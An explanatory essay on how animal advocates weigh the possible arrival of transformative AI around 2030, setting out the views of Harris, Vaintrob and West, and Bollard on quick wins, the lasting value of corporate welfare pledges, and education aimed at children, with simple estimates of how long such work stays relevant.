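In *Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon* (2025), Jamie Harris argues that advocates should change their plans because transformative AI could arrive by about 2030. They could focus on quick results, such as helping shrimp farmers adopt more humane slaughter methods. Or they could prepare for the transition by opposing bans on cell-grown meat, saving money, or persuading AI companies to take animals into account. Harris does not say which of these is best.

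Vaintrob and West agree that timing matters but think radical changes to the movement are not yet warranted. They would give almost no weight to effects after the transition unless advocates have a specific reason to expect them to last. To show how much this matters, they use an analysis of Anima International's work in Poland, which estimated how long companies' animal-welfare pledges would stay relevant. The median estimate was 37 years, but it fell to 9 when Vaintrob and West allowed for the chance that AI would make the pledges irrelevant. They call their calculation oversimplified and do not strongly endorse it.

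If the risk were the same every year, just under 2% of pledges would become irrelevant annually with a median of 37 years, and about 7% with a median of 9 years. The difference is proportionally greater for slow campaigns, and Harris notes that many corporate campaigns take three to five years to make a difference. If the median is counted from the start of a four-year campaign, the pledge would be useful for about 33 years on the first estimate and 5 on the second.

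Bollard thinks this dismisses later effects too readily. He sketched six possible worlds in 2050, and in three of them a McDonald's promise to buy only cage-free eggs would still matter. West replied that companies already feel justified in abandoning such promises when egg prices rise about 40%, so the upheaval of an AI transition would give them a much better excuse.

Harris has a different worry about concentrating on quick results. If factory farming still exists when transformative AI arrives, its long-term effects could matter far more than any suffering advocates prevented in the meantime. Work to abolish it might achieve nothing if the transition is early, but Harris still considers switching to quick results the least promising option. The disagreement is mainly about whether anything advocates achieve now will predictably affect the world after the transition.

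The value of work aimed at schoolchildren depends heavily on the answer. If moral views settle early, childhood may be the best time to influence them, but a ten-year-old won't vote for eight years. Suppose every ten-year-old from now on takes a course that makes them 10 percentage points more likely to oppose factory farming for life. In the 60-year model, people who took the course would make up only 1.7% of adults after 9 years, raising opposition among all adults by less than 0.2 points. After 37 years they would make up 48% of adults, and opposition would have risen by almost 5 points.

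Vaintrob and West suggest a very simple rule of ignoring any benefit that takes more than ten years to arrive. This would exclude most of the value of teaching ten-year-olds, unless the children changed what their families ate. It would exclude less of the value of teaching seventeen-year-olds, who can vote within a year.
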